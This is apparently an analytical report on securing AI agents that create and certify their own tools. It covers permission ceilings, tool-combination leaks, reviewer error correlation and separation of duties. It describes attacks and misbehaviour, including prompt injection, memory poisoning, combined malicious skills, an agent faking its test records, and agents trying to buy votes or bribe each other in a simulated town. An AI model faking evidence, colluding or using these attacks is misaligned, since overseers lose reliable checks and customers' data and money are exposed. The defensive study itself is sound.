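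The agent had the right to create new versions of itself and, because it controlled the logging, much of the right to certify them. Rule C4 would have required someone to confirm that each new version still wrote an adequate log. Rule E4 alone would have been enough only if the laboratory had included the logging code in the protected lists. Instructing the agent not to touch the markers was not enough, and the laboratory needed to make them impossible to change.

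### Keeping the lists, policy and checker out of reach

The most direct remedy is to store the permission lists, the policy and the checking software where the agent cannot change them. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds the requirement that the harness collect the evidence for a check without relying on code the agent can change.

A company can already give Codex requirements that override a user's own settings, according to *MCP Security in Codex CLI* (2026). An administrator can deliver them from the cloud, through software for managing company Macs, or in a file on the machine. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a compatible value and notifies the user. But the guide places the Windows file in the user's home folder, where an agent running with that user's permissions may be able to change it. A firm that uses this method should check who can write to the file.

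Zhou's astronomy pipeline, whose agents cannot change the checking code, also restricts what counts as evidence. It accepts a number in an agent's report only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the original request, or if the agent says where to find it in a published paper. It does not accept shell output, because an agent could use a shell to print any number.

The agents could still extend their own toolkit under these restrictions. Across four research projects, the pipeline committed 17 new or extended tools, with model calls costing between $35 and $377 per project. The retailer could get a similar benefit by letting its refund agent propose registry entries and having a certifier decide on them. Each proposal would be raw input, with no effect until the admission procedure accepted it.

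An agent that cannot edit the checks cannot correct a bad rule. Zhou's strict reviewer held up many changes that had no planted defect, and an agent that could edit the checks would have avoided those delays. Instead, the lead agent can dispute a rejection, and the reviewer then reads the same code again with the lead's reply. A second review may rescue a good tool, but a persuasive agent could also use it to get a bad one approved.

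Restricting the agent also inconveniences ordinary users. People often ask a coding agent to set up a new project, which can include choosing its tools and settings. If the agent may no longer change them, it has to stop and ask. A firm can reduce the interruptions by letting the agent change harmless settings, such as the editor's colours, provided that these settings and the permissions are in separate files.

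### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

Many firms plan to give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. This can conflict with rule E4, because an agent that produces the evidence for widening its permissions is helping to change them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a limit that such evidence cannot change.

In their scheme, the user sets three things when issuing a grant:

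- a ceiling B, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant
- an initial authority P₀, which lies within B
- a list of the kinds of change to the agent or its task that the grant can survive

Suppose the retailer lets its agent refund delivery fees on late parcels, with a ceiling of 1,500 euros a day, enough for about 300 refunds of 4.99 euros. The agent starts with a limit of 50 euros a day, and the grant allows an increase to 500 after 200 refunds without a complaint. The agent can lose authority at any time but can gain it only by meeting a condition like this.

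If P′ is the authority that the system proposes for the agent at some later time, the authority it actually receives is

P = P′ ∩ B

so anything outside the ceiling drops out. An excellent record on late parcels could never earn the agent permission to refund returned goods. The retailer would have to issue a new grant.

Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay within the ceiling. Write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor, the part of the harness that checks each action, believes an action a will have. Write Eff(a) for the effects it really has. The monitor admits the action only if Req(a) lies within P, which gives

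Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that every effect that matters goes through the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, and that an agent never gives a helper it starts more authority than the user's ceiling allows. It also assumes that the agent cannot change the monitor, so the theorem depends on much the same protection as rule E4.

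The ceiling matters because a good record is weak evidence about an agent under attack. An attacker who controls the refund agent could make 200 correct refunds and then use the higher limit to steal. The agent might also fake the record, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its tests. Zhang and Zhang conclude that if the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the system can guarantee only the full ceiling, however low the current limit is. To guarantee a limit below 1,500 euros a day, the retailer needs at least one condition that the agent cannot satisfy alone, such as an outside audit or a manager's signature.

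This is a reasonable way to let trust grow, because the retailer can decide in advance how much it could afford to lose. But the ceiling is hard to choose. If a snowstorm delays 2,000 parcels, the refunds come to almost 10,000 euros, and the agent has to stop at 1,500 until someone issues a new grant. A ceiling of 10,000 euros avoids that interruption, but the retailer could then lose that much every day. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this trade-off and have not yet measured how often such interruptions would happen.

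Like any other grant, a ceiling does nothing about wrong refunds that stay within it.

### When a changed agent needs a new grant

An agent that stays below its ceiling may still have changed since the retailer assessed it. It may now use a different model, have new tools or follow an instruction it has saved. Zhang and Zhang therefore separate whether a grant is still valid from how much authority it gives. If the agent or its task changes in a way the grant does not cover, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action would be harmless.

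They list six kinds of change that can make an old grant unsuitable. The table applies them to the refund agent.

| Kind of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the agent | The retailer switches to a different model | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | A new version of batch_refund can contact another payment service | Work out again what the agent can affect, then narrow its authority or ask for a new grant |
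| Delegation | The agent starts a helper to read courier records | Give the helper less authority, for that subtask only |
| Phase of the task | The agent moves from listing refunds to paying them | Require separate permission for the new phase |
| Trust in its sources | The agent saves a customer's note as a lasting instruction | Record where the text came from, and review it before any large payment |
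| Enforcement | Someone switches off the sandbox or the approval prompt | Stop, and allow the change only through a separate route outside the agent's authority |

One event can belong to several categories. In Forever's test, text from an untrusted source became an instruction, the agent gained a tool server, and the new session ran without its usual restrictions.

Changes of phase are easy to overlook because the agent's model, code and tools may stay the same. The refund agent, for example, needs much more authority to pay 300 customers than to list them. A harness that requires a new grant only when the tools change would miss this change of phase.

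Failing to notice a change in the tools themselves can be just as serious. In versions of Cursor up to 1.2.4, after a user approved a tool server, someone who could write to the shared project could replace the command behind it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records that Cursor gave no warning and did not ask again. That person could create a new program that ran under the old one's certificate. Rule C2 requires a certificate for the program that actually runs, so the replacement should have needed its own approval. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

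Other coding agents have a broader form of the problem. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI read project files that can specify which tools to start. Once a user has trusted a folder, the agent may not ask again when those files change. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex 0.143.0 started a local tool server listed in a trusted project's settings before the user had typed anything. Codex did require a second approval for hooks, which are commands that an agent runs automatically at set moments. A similar check would be useful for tool servers.

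Asking for permission again after every change would make a learning agent almost unusable. If the refund agent saves a short note about each order and any change to its stored data cancels its grant, 300 orders could require 300 new grants. Checking only its list of tools would cause far fewer interruptions but would miss a new model, a new instruction or a new phase of the task. It could also miss a change on a remote server, a weakness exploited in the AIR skill test.

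Too many requests also make people less careful, as Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed. A retailer whose agents produce thirty new versions of tools a day should therefore not ask a manager to renew thirty grants. If an automatic check can show that only three of those versions change what a tool may affect, the manager has only three requests to consider. The other 27 need no wider authority, but they still need to be certified as correct.

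This works only if the automatic check is reliable. Zhang and Zhang suggest measuring how often a changed agent has an effect outside its original permissions and how often a harmless change suspends its grant. They have not run that experiment, so their work does not yet show how many interruptions a given level of safety would require.

They also leave open how to withdraw authority across generations of agents. Suppose the retailer cancels agent 1's grant after discovering that a customer's note had influenced it. The harness can refuse agent 1's next call, but batch_refund may still be in the registry, and agents that agent 1 started may have saved other tools. Someone has to trace those tools and decide which certificates are still valid. Until then, the retailer must either suspend all the tools or keep running programs from an author it no longer trusts.

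## Combining tools: why separately certified tools can still do harm together

Clark and Wilson's induction argument lets a certifier examine each program once and ignore the order in which agents run them. This works for any rule about the state of the data at a single moment, such as "No refund exceeds the price paid", which an auditor could check from the records without knowing which programs had run.

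The argument fails for rules about the order of steps, when no tool checks that order, and for rules about where information goes.

### What the records cannot show

Suppose company policy requires an agent to compare the courier's scan with the order before it pays a refund. One tool makes the comparison and another pays. If the agent pays first and compares afterwards, the ledger ends up the same as if it had followed the policy, so nobody can find the mistake by inspecting the ledger. Clark and Wilson used this problem as their example of a check that the system should enforce. The comparison tool could add a mark to the order record, and the payment service could refuse any order without one. Paying first would then break a rule about the state of the data ("every refunded order has a mark"), so the induction argument applies again. However, someone has to realise that the sequence matters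 before anyone can add the mark.

Secrecy is harder to turn into a rule about the records. Customers' addresses are secret from a supplier if changing an address would make no difference to anything the supplier receives. Security researchers call this noninterference. Checking it requires comparing two possible histories, so an auditor cannot establish it by looking only at the history that happened.

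### Two harmless tools

Suppose agent 1 writes export_orders, which copies order records to a file in a shared folder so that the finance staff can open them in a spreadsheet. A certifier confirms that the tool changes no records and sends nothing outside the company. A month earlier, agent 2 wrote upload_file, which sends a file from the same folder to the retailer's box supplier, who needs a weekly forecast of box sizes. A certifier confirmed that this tool contacts only the supplier and leaves the ledger alone.

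Both certificates are correct. A manager asks an agent to send the supplier this week's order figures. The agent calls export_orders and then upload_file, which puts the names and addresses of 300 customers on another company's server. The ledger still balances, every hash matches, and the log contains two ordinary calls. Nobody attacked the system, and neither certifier missed a fault in the code. When the certifier approved upload_file, no tool put customers' records in the folder it uploads from.

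Limits on authority do not prevent separately certified tools from doing harm together if one agent legitimately has access to both private files and an unrestricted network connection. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M lets a person grant the same agent both.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a file reader and a web client. It also cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when an agent used more than one tool.

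*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden result f requires both, so the agents can reach f together but not alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and says the contribution is applying it to agents. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. This shows that tools often depend on each other in this way, but not how many combinations are dangerous.

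### Skills that do harm only together

An attacker can create such combinations on purpose. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 213 test cases in which an attacker spreads a harmful goal over several skills. In one, three skills help a doctor review prescriptions. Each contains a small change that a developer could plausibly defend, but together the changes remove a warning about a severe drug interaction before it reaches the doctor.

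Five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the cases from real skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace. One agent chose a realistic task that needs several skills, and a second modified those skills. A third reviewed each modified skill separately, without knowing the plan, and sent back any that looked suspicious. The fourth wrote a user's request and input files, and the fifth judged whether the harm occurred. Three human experts then checked the candidates, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. The cases cover ten fields of work and use an average of 3.25 skills each.

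Zhu and colleagues ran the cases on OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with eight models. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, ranging from 76.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% with Qwen 3 72B. The researchers kept only cases that had already succeeded once, so these rates don't estimate how often such attacks would work in practice. The models are also older than the best ones now available. When the researchers restored one skill to its original form in the cases with three skills, the success rate fell to between 13% and 18%, so most of the harm came from the combination.

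Five scanners that examine one skill at a time passed between 86.6% and 94.3% of the modified skills. They passed only slightly more of the originals, between 91.3% and 96.8%, so a scanner's verdict was a poor indicator of whether anyone had tampered with a skill. Selection explains part of this, since every case had to pass one of these scanners during construction.

Scanning all the skills in a case together barely helped. Three scanners that did this approved between 81.7% and 83.0% of the modified sets, and one of them approved the same number of modified and original sets. Four defences that watch the agent while it works missed 88.5% of the attacks on average.

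Zhu and colleagues propose a scanner that has a model work through three steps before judging whether a combination of skills is unsafe. The model summarises what each skill does and under which conditions, identifies what the skills would do in sequence that none does alone, and describes a situation in which this would happen. The scanner cut the share of missed attacks by more than 30 percentage points when each skill built on the one before. It helped less when the skills contributed separate pieces to the final result, and least when a case mixed the two patterns. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept.

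A check on the final result could be simpler for some of these cases. A separate program could compare the patient's records with the summary and require every severe interaction to appear, regardless of which skill removed the warning. The retailer's ceiling on refunds works the same way. But such checks cover only the harms that someone thought to specify.

### Labels that follow the data

One remedy for leaks is to record where data came from and check that record whenever data leaves. Agent libOS, Zhang's runtime that tests each operation against six conditions, does this as a separate check, so an agent may have the right to call upload_file but still not be allowed to send a particular file.

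The runtime attaches labels to data, including its sensitivity and reliability. When a program combines several sources, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest reliability among them. The file that export_orders writes would therefore be as sensitive as the order records. The runtime keeps the labels itself, so neither a tool that reformats the data nor an agent that passes it to a helper can remove them.

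A list sets the highest sensitivity of data that each recipient, such as a web service or a person, may receive. Only the host software can change this list, so an agent cannot declare a recipient trustworthy in a tool call. A recipient that isn't on the list may receive only data of normal sensitivity. For some recipients, a person can approve a one-time exception for an exact payload. The original data keeps its sensitivity label.

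The reliability label also helps against prompt injection. An operation can require a minimum reliability level, and people cannot waive that minimum by approving a release. If refunds required reliable data, an agent could not base a refund on a customer's note.

These checks have limits:

- Labels spread. Once an agent has read one customer's record, the runtime may treat even its forecast of box sizes as sensitive, because it never assumes that the model ignored something it read. People then have to approve many harmless releases, and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggests that they would soon stop reading them.
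- Zhang does not claim to guarantee noninterference. A supplier might, for example, learn something from whether a file arrives at all.
- The runtime cannot stop an approved recipient from passing the data on.
- The labels help only if someone has marked the order records as sensitive in the first place.

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much a similar scheme forbids. They wrote 16 security policies for 32 tools and checked every combination of two or three policies. In the strict mode, every tool in a session must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any of them handles. In the looser mode, tools with different clearances can work together, but only "public" data may reach a tool that sends data outside.

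| Combination | Number | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

Either mode would have stopped the upload of customers' addresses. The figures depend on the policies the researchers chose and count combinations rather than real jobs, so they do not measure how much useful work a retailer would lose. Still, even the looser mode bans more than half of all three-way combinations, which could seriously hinder agents that routinely chain tools.

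*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) similarly checks a tool before admission and then checks each call against the current task. Contacting the network may be fine for a weather query but not after the agent has read sensitive files. Its rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly but did substantially worse without the ones about combinations. Twenty scenarios are too few to show how the rules would handle combinations that nobody anticipated.

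### Separating private data from the network

Another remedy is to give no agent both private data and a way to send it out. Eisenach and colleagues describe a pattern for L3M with two agents that communicate only by messages. The first can read the private files but has no network access, while the second can search the web but cannot read the files. In the retailer's case, the first agent could ask which courier routes were late on a given day, and the second would look up the answer.

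This puts a mathematical limit on leaks. Write S for the private data, M for everything the private agent sends to the public one, E for everything the public agent sends to the outside world, and Z for the public material it starts from. If M has a fixed length of k bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The first term is how much an outsider who already knows Z could learn about the private data, S, from E. It cannot exceed what M reveals about S, because the public agent knows nothing else about S and cannot create information about it by processing M. M cannot reveal more than its entropy, H, which measures how uncertain its content is. A message of k bytes has an entropy of at most 8k bits, so the limit for a 20-byte message is 160 bits, however many web pages the public agent visits.

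The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The public agent learns about the private data only through M. A person who copies text from one agent to the other breaks this assumption.
- M includes every message, so ten messages of 20 bytes count as 200 bytes.
- The private agent pads its messages to a fixed length. Otherwise the length itself can carry information.
- The agents have no other way to signal to each other, for example through a shared file or the timing of messages.

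Eisenach and colleagues point out that L3M's grants set up the split but do not prove these assumptions, and that L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the messages. L3M also does not require anyone to use the pattern.

Even a small leak can be serious, since a 20-byte message can hold three 16-digit card numbers at about 53 bits each. The private agent can reduce the risk by choosing from a list of options that the public agent offers instead of writing freely. A choice among N options reveals at most log₂ N bits, or eight bits for 256 options. This assumes that the public agent understands the options independently, since an option that contained private data would leak it too.

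Eisenach and colleagues have also designed a meter, not yet part of L3M, for agents that must handle both private data and outside connections. For each kind of data, the meter counts the bytes an agent has read and the bytes the agent has sent since. The agent can leak no more of that data than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that reads 64 private bytes and then sends two requests of 50 bytes can leak at most 64 bytes, even though it sent 100. The meter counts data when the agent reads it, because once a model has reworded the data, nobody can tell which private record a given byte came from.

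Neither method suits batch_refund very well. The program has to read order records and send payment details to an outside service, so the two kinds of access cannot be fully separated. It also reads and sends so much that a limit based on the totals would be very loose. Restricting who receives the data and which fields they get is more useful for this tool.

### Judging a new tool against the registry

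Since a harmless tool can become dangerous when another one is added, a certifier has to check each new tool against those already in the registry. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 tools and 44,850 for 300. When a tool is revised, the certifier has to recheck every pair that includes it.

A retailer whose agents save ten new tools a day would have 300 after a month. If the agents also produce thirty versions a day, each version has to be compared with the 299 other tools, for a total of nearly 9,000 comparisons a day. At 30 cents each, slightly more than Zhou's reviewing model cost, the comparisons would cost about $2,700 a day, while reviewing the thirty versions individually would cost $9. The daily cost also tends to rise because, as Lin and colleagues observe, a dangerous tool that proves useful tends to stay in the library. Retiring unused tools helps a lot,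 since halving the number of tools removes about three quarters of the pairs.

Checking every pair of tools can still miss harm that takes three. Suppose upload_file accepts only compressed archives, and a third tool compresses files. Then no two of export_orders, upload_file and the compression tool can leak anything, but all three together can. A check on pairs would miss many of the cases in the study by Zhu and colleagues for the same reason. With 300 tools, there are about 4.5 million groups of three to check.

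The retailer can avoid most of these comparisons by dividing the tools among agents. Ten separate groups of 30 tools have 4,350 pairs in total instead of 44,850. This works only if data cannot pass between groups, and a shared folder is enough to connect them.

A better approach is to have people judge each tool once and let software work out the combinations. A certifier records what kind of data a tool reads and where it can send data. The software then calculates everything a set of tools can do together. Spera's method starts with the capabilities an agent has, adds whatever those make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the rule list, so it is practical for a large registry. Schneider and colleagues also combine all the tools' policies at once. In their scheme, adding a tool can only tighten a session's limits,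 so a reviewer can concentrate on the new tool.

Such a calculation can also show that banning a tool achieves nothing. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) recommends judging an agent's list of tools by every effect the agent can reach, directly or indirectly. If the retailer removes upload_file but the agent can start a helper that still has it, the helper can still send the customers' records to the supplier.

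The software can find only the dangers that the recorded facts and rules describe. If nobody records that the compression tool's output contains whatever its input contained, the software will miss the leak through the three tools. Each tool's description therefore needs the same protection as its certificate. If the agent that wrote export_orders could also label the tool's output "public", it would in effect be certifying every combination that includes the tool.

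## Collusion and shared errors among agent instances

Dividing the rights over a tool protects the retailer only if the parties don't collude or make the same errors. Clark and Wilson's method assumes, as auditors routinely do, that employees have not colluded. They admitted that this might seem risky, but argued that the method had proved very effective against fraud in practice.

This defence depends on the fact that a clerk who wants a colleague to record a false delivery has to ask, and the colleague may refuse or report it. Two agent instances can make the same mistake without either asking the other. If agent 1 and its reviewer run on the same model, whatever made agent 1 overlook the double payment may make the reviewer overlook it too.

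Choosing reviewers at random helps against an attacker who controls one of them, but not against an error that they all share. If the attacker controls one reviewer in ten, a bad tool has a 10% chance of reaching that reviewer. But if the author can submit five times and gets a new random reviewer each time, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The harness should therefore send a rejected tool back to the same reviewer.

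### Policies that require several parties

Li, Bizri and Tripunitara (2004), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, gave the requirement an exact form. Suppose a task needs n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and the policy requires at least k users to complete it. The system is safe if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions. If perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds, then every choice of k − 1 users must satisfy

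perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}.

In Clark and Wilson's example, a purchase has four steps, from the order to the payment. A firm might require at least three people for the whole task and two different people for the order and the payment. If Alice can perform two of the steps and Bob the other two, neither can complete the purchase alone, but they can complete it together, which breaks the three-person policy.

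The same notation describes the rights to create, certify and run a tool. A policy over all three rights with k = 2 only prevents one agent from holding all three. With k = 3, each right needs a different holder. Clark and Wilson's basic rule amounts to two smaller policies with k = 2, one covering create and run and the other covering certify and run. This leaves a gap because no policy covers create and certify, so one agent may hold both.

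A firm can enforce such a policy in two ways. Static separation assigns permissions in advance so that no group smaller than k can complete the task. Dynamic separation keeps a history of each task and stops a user from performing two conflicting steps on the same item. Under a dynamic rule, agent 2 could write one refund tool and run another, but could not both write and run batch_refund. Dynamic separation needs fewer agents because any agent can take any role.

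Static separation has a loophole when roles change. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who orders goods, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Some systems only stop a user from taking two conflicting roles in the same session, so Bob can avoid the restriction by starting a new one. Agents have more chances to use both loopholes because they change roles and sessions far more often than clerks do. The registry must therefore keep a record of who wrote and certified each tool for as long as the tool exists.

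Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a system satisfies such policies is coNP-complete. Their proof uses set cover, the known hard problem of determining whether some B sets from a collection together contain every item on a list. They turn each item into a permission and each set into a user, and let k = B + 1. The policy then fails exactly when B users together hold all the permissions. Anyone who finds such a group can quickly demonstrate the violation, but no known fast method can always establish that none exists.

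This is not a serious obstacle for a tool registry, because k is small. For k = 2, the harness checks each agent separately, and for k = 3 it checks each pair. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The harder problem is that the definition treats any two users as separate parties.

### What counts as a second principal

One operator can start a hundred agent instances, and a harness that only counts credentials will treat them as a hundred principals. In a Sybil attack, one party deliberately creates many identities to outvote everyone else. Jing quotes an industry analysis, according to which agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

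Whether two instances are really separate depends on what might go wrong. A second, different model may catch errors the first tends to miss, but it offers little protection against a dishonest engineer who controls both. The table lists four reasons an author and its reviewer can fail together.

| Shared cause | How both could fail on batch_refund | What needs to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The author forgets that a slow payment may still go through, and the reviewer doesn't think of it either | The model |
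| Same injected text | A customer's note persuades the author to add an exception and the reviewer to accept it | What each one reads |
| Same memory | Both recall a saved note that orders from one address need no checks | What each one has stored |
| Same operator | An engineer in a hurry tells the author to skip a test and the reviewer not to ask for it | Who controls the instructions and credentials |

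None of these requires an agreement. In collusion, by contrast, one agent changes what it does to help another, for example by approving a tool it knows is faulty. Blocking messages between the author and the reviewer makes it harder for them to collude but does not remove a blind spot that both learned in training.

An attacker's influence on shared memory can be difficult to recognise. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes an agent that reads a hostile web page and saves a summary in its own words. Weeks later the summary looks like an ordinary note by the agent, and nothing connects it to the page. A reviewer that consults the note receives the attacker's content without visiting the page.

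### How much a shared error costs

Suppose a new tool is harmful with probability p and its reviewer fails with probability q. If the two events are independent, both happen with probability pq. In general, the probability is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two events, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The second term is their covariance, which equals ρ times the product of their standard deviations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for two models that both accept a false claim.

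The table sets both p and q to 5%.

| Correlation ρ | Tools that are harmful and get past the reviewer | Share of harmful tools that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A retailer whose agents write 300 tools a month would admit about one harmful tool a month if the reviewer's errors were independent of the writer's, and about eight if the correlation between them (ρ) were 0.5. The reviewer makes errors equally often in both cases, but with the higher correlation most of them occur on harmful tools.

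A test on faults that somebody else planted therefore cannot establish how safe a reviewer is for a particular author, because ρ depends on whether the reviewer misses the faults that this author tends to make.

A reviewer's accuracy also limits how many harmful tools get through, because the probability that both author and reviewer fail cannot exceed the smaller of p and q. With a reviewer that fails only 1% of the time, at most 1% of tools are harmful and approved, however similar the reviewer is to the author. This is lower than the 1.5% in the table for a reviewer that fails 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.26. A retailer could therefore do better with a more accurate reviewer from the author's own provider than with a weaker one from another provider.

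### Errors that separate authors share

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities used the same specification to independently write 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

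Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. This was far more than would be expected if versions failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. Some inputs were harder to handle, and students who had not copied from each other made mistakes on the same ones.

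Separate authors can therefore make the same errors even without a shared memory or employer. Language models have more in common than those students did, because their makers train them on much of the same public text.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much it helps to pair models from different families. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims. They read each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

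Pairing models from different families barely reduced the errors that both models made. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, against 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the two models came from the same family.

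The benefit could be larger for a reviewer that rarely fails. The models in this study were wrong often enough that many shared errors would have happened by chance. If p and q were both 5%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the harmful tools that get through from 2.0% to 1.5%, about a quarter. This assumes the same correlations hold for rarer errors, which the study did not test. Gorbett and colleagues also point out that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work than when both judge the same fixed claims.

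Other recent measurements of different families give similar or higher correlations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on two sets of questions. On a broad mix of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families.

Better models may also share a larger proportion of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern continues,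 better models will make fewer errors and share more of those that remain.

These studies used claims and exam questions, so their correlations are only a rough guide to reviews of an agent's own tools.

### What more reviewers add

The retailer could ask several models to review each tool. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that carry as much information as k correlated ones:

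k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

However many models join the panel, it cannot be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, so the other eight models added almost no accuracy. Kohli's figure for the human annotators was 5.8 independent votes, which suggests that people's judgements on this task overlap less than models' do.

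Majority voting is a poor way to approve a payment tool. If one objection is enough to block the tool, a faulty one is approved only when every reviewer misses the fault. Kohli's nine models were each wrong on about 32% of the questions, but all nine were wrong together on only 5.1%. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 0.004%. Letting any reviewer block a tool also causes more false alarms, which were already common with the single strict reviewer in Zhou's tests.

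A firm cannot work out how often all its reviewers will fail by comparing them two at a time. Imagine three reviewers and four equally common kinds of faulty tool:

- In one firm, the first reviewer misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 2 and 3. At least one reviewer catches every tool.
- In another firm, the first misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4. All three miss kind 1, so a quarter of the faulty tools get through.

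In both firms, each reviewer misses half of the faulty tools, and any two reviewers' misses are uncorrelated. Chen proved more generally that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is imprecise because it comes from so few problems, but Chen also found an excess of shared failures on programming tasks. To learn how well its reviewers work together, a retailer should give them all the same known bad tools and count the ones that every reviewer approves.

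Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. For example, the retailer could ask each reviewer, in separate sessions, whether batch_refund can pay an order twice and whether it can never do so. A reviewer that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and if two reviewers do this, they must have shared an error. On three of the study's datasets, such contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check misses errors when both reviewers consistently give the same wrong answer, so a clean result does not prove that a tool is safe.

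### When models mark similar work

Reviewing models may also rate work that resembles their own too highly. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models prefer their own text. Kim and colleagues found that shared errors alone can produce some of what looks like favouritism.

In their test, one model's answers served as the answer key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, particularly those from the same company, because models gained credit whenever they made the same mistake as the marker. The marker could not have been favouring work it recognised, because it had only answered the questions.

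Hiding the author's name from a reviewer may prevent deliberate favours, but it would remove only part of the bias. If the author and reviewer models both wrongly treat retrying a payment as safe, the reviewer will accept the retry even when the author's name is hidden. Finding this error requires a reviewer with different knowledge, or a test in which the payment service completes a payment and then reports an error.

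### Tool votes in Emergence World

There is less evidence on whether agents coordinate. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four. The agents could trade, publish articles, change the town's constitution and add tools to a shared registry.

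A new tool had to go through several steps:

1. An agent proposed the tool at the town hall, and at least 70% of the votes had to be in favour.
2. The author attached the code, if the proposal did not already include it.
3. A separate code-review agent looked for bugs and security flaws.
4. An administrator, also a model, made a final check and entered the tool in the registry, where every agent could call it.

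This looks like strict separation, but the vote may come before the code exists. In that case, the voters approve only an idea, and only the code reviewer and the administrator certify the program. The author may also run the tool afterwards, as in the arrangement where authors run their own tools once they are approved.

Only two tools entered a registry, one in the Claude town and one in the mixed town. The agents called them nine times in total, which is far too little to show whether the review would stop bad code.

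The other votes are more informative. In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour, even though their instructions told them not to vote for everything. In the mixed town, where agents cast the most votes, approval was around 55%. The Gemini town also consisted of copies of one model, but its approval rate stayed between 55% and 85%, so copies don't necessarily approve each other's ideas automatically. The Claude agents may also have made better proposals, and these figures come from a single run of each town.

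Akkil and colleagues also checked whether agents had bought or traded votes. In the Grok town alone, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. When the researchers checked the records of votes and payments, they found only two trades across all five towns. In one, two agents exchanged votes, and in the other, an agent paid for a vote but the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the money. None of the bribes went through.

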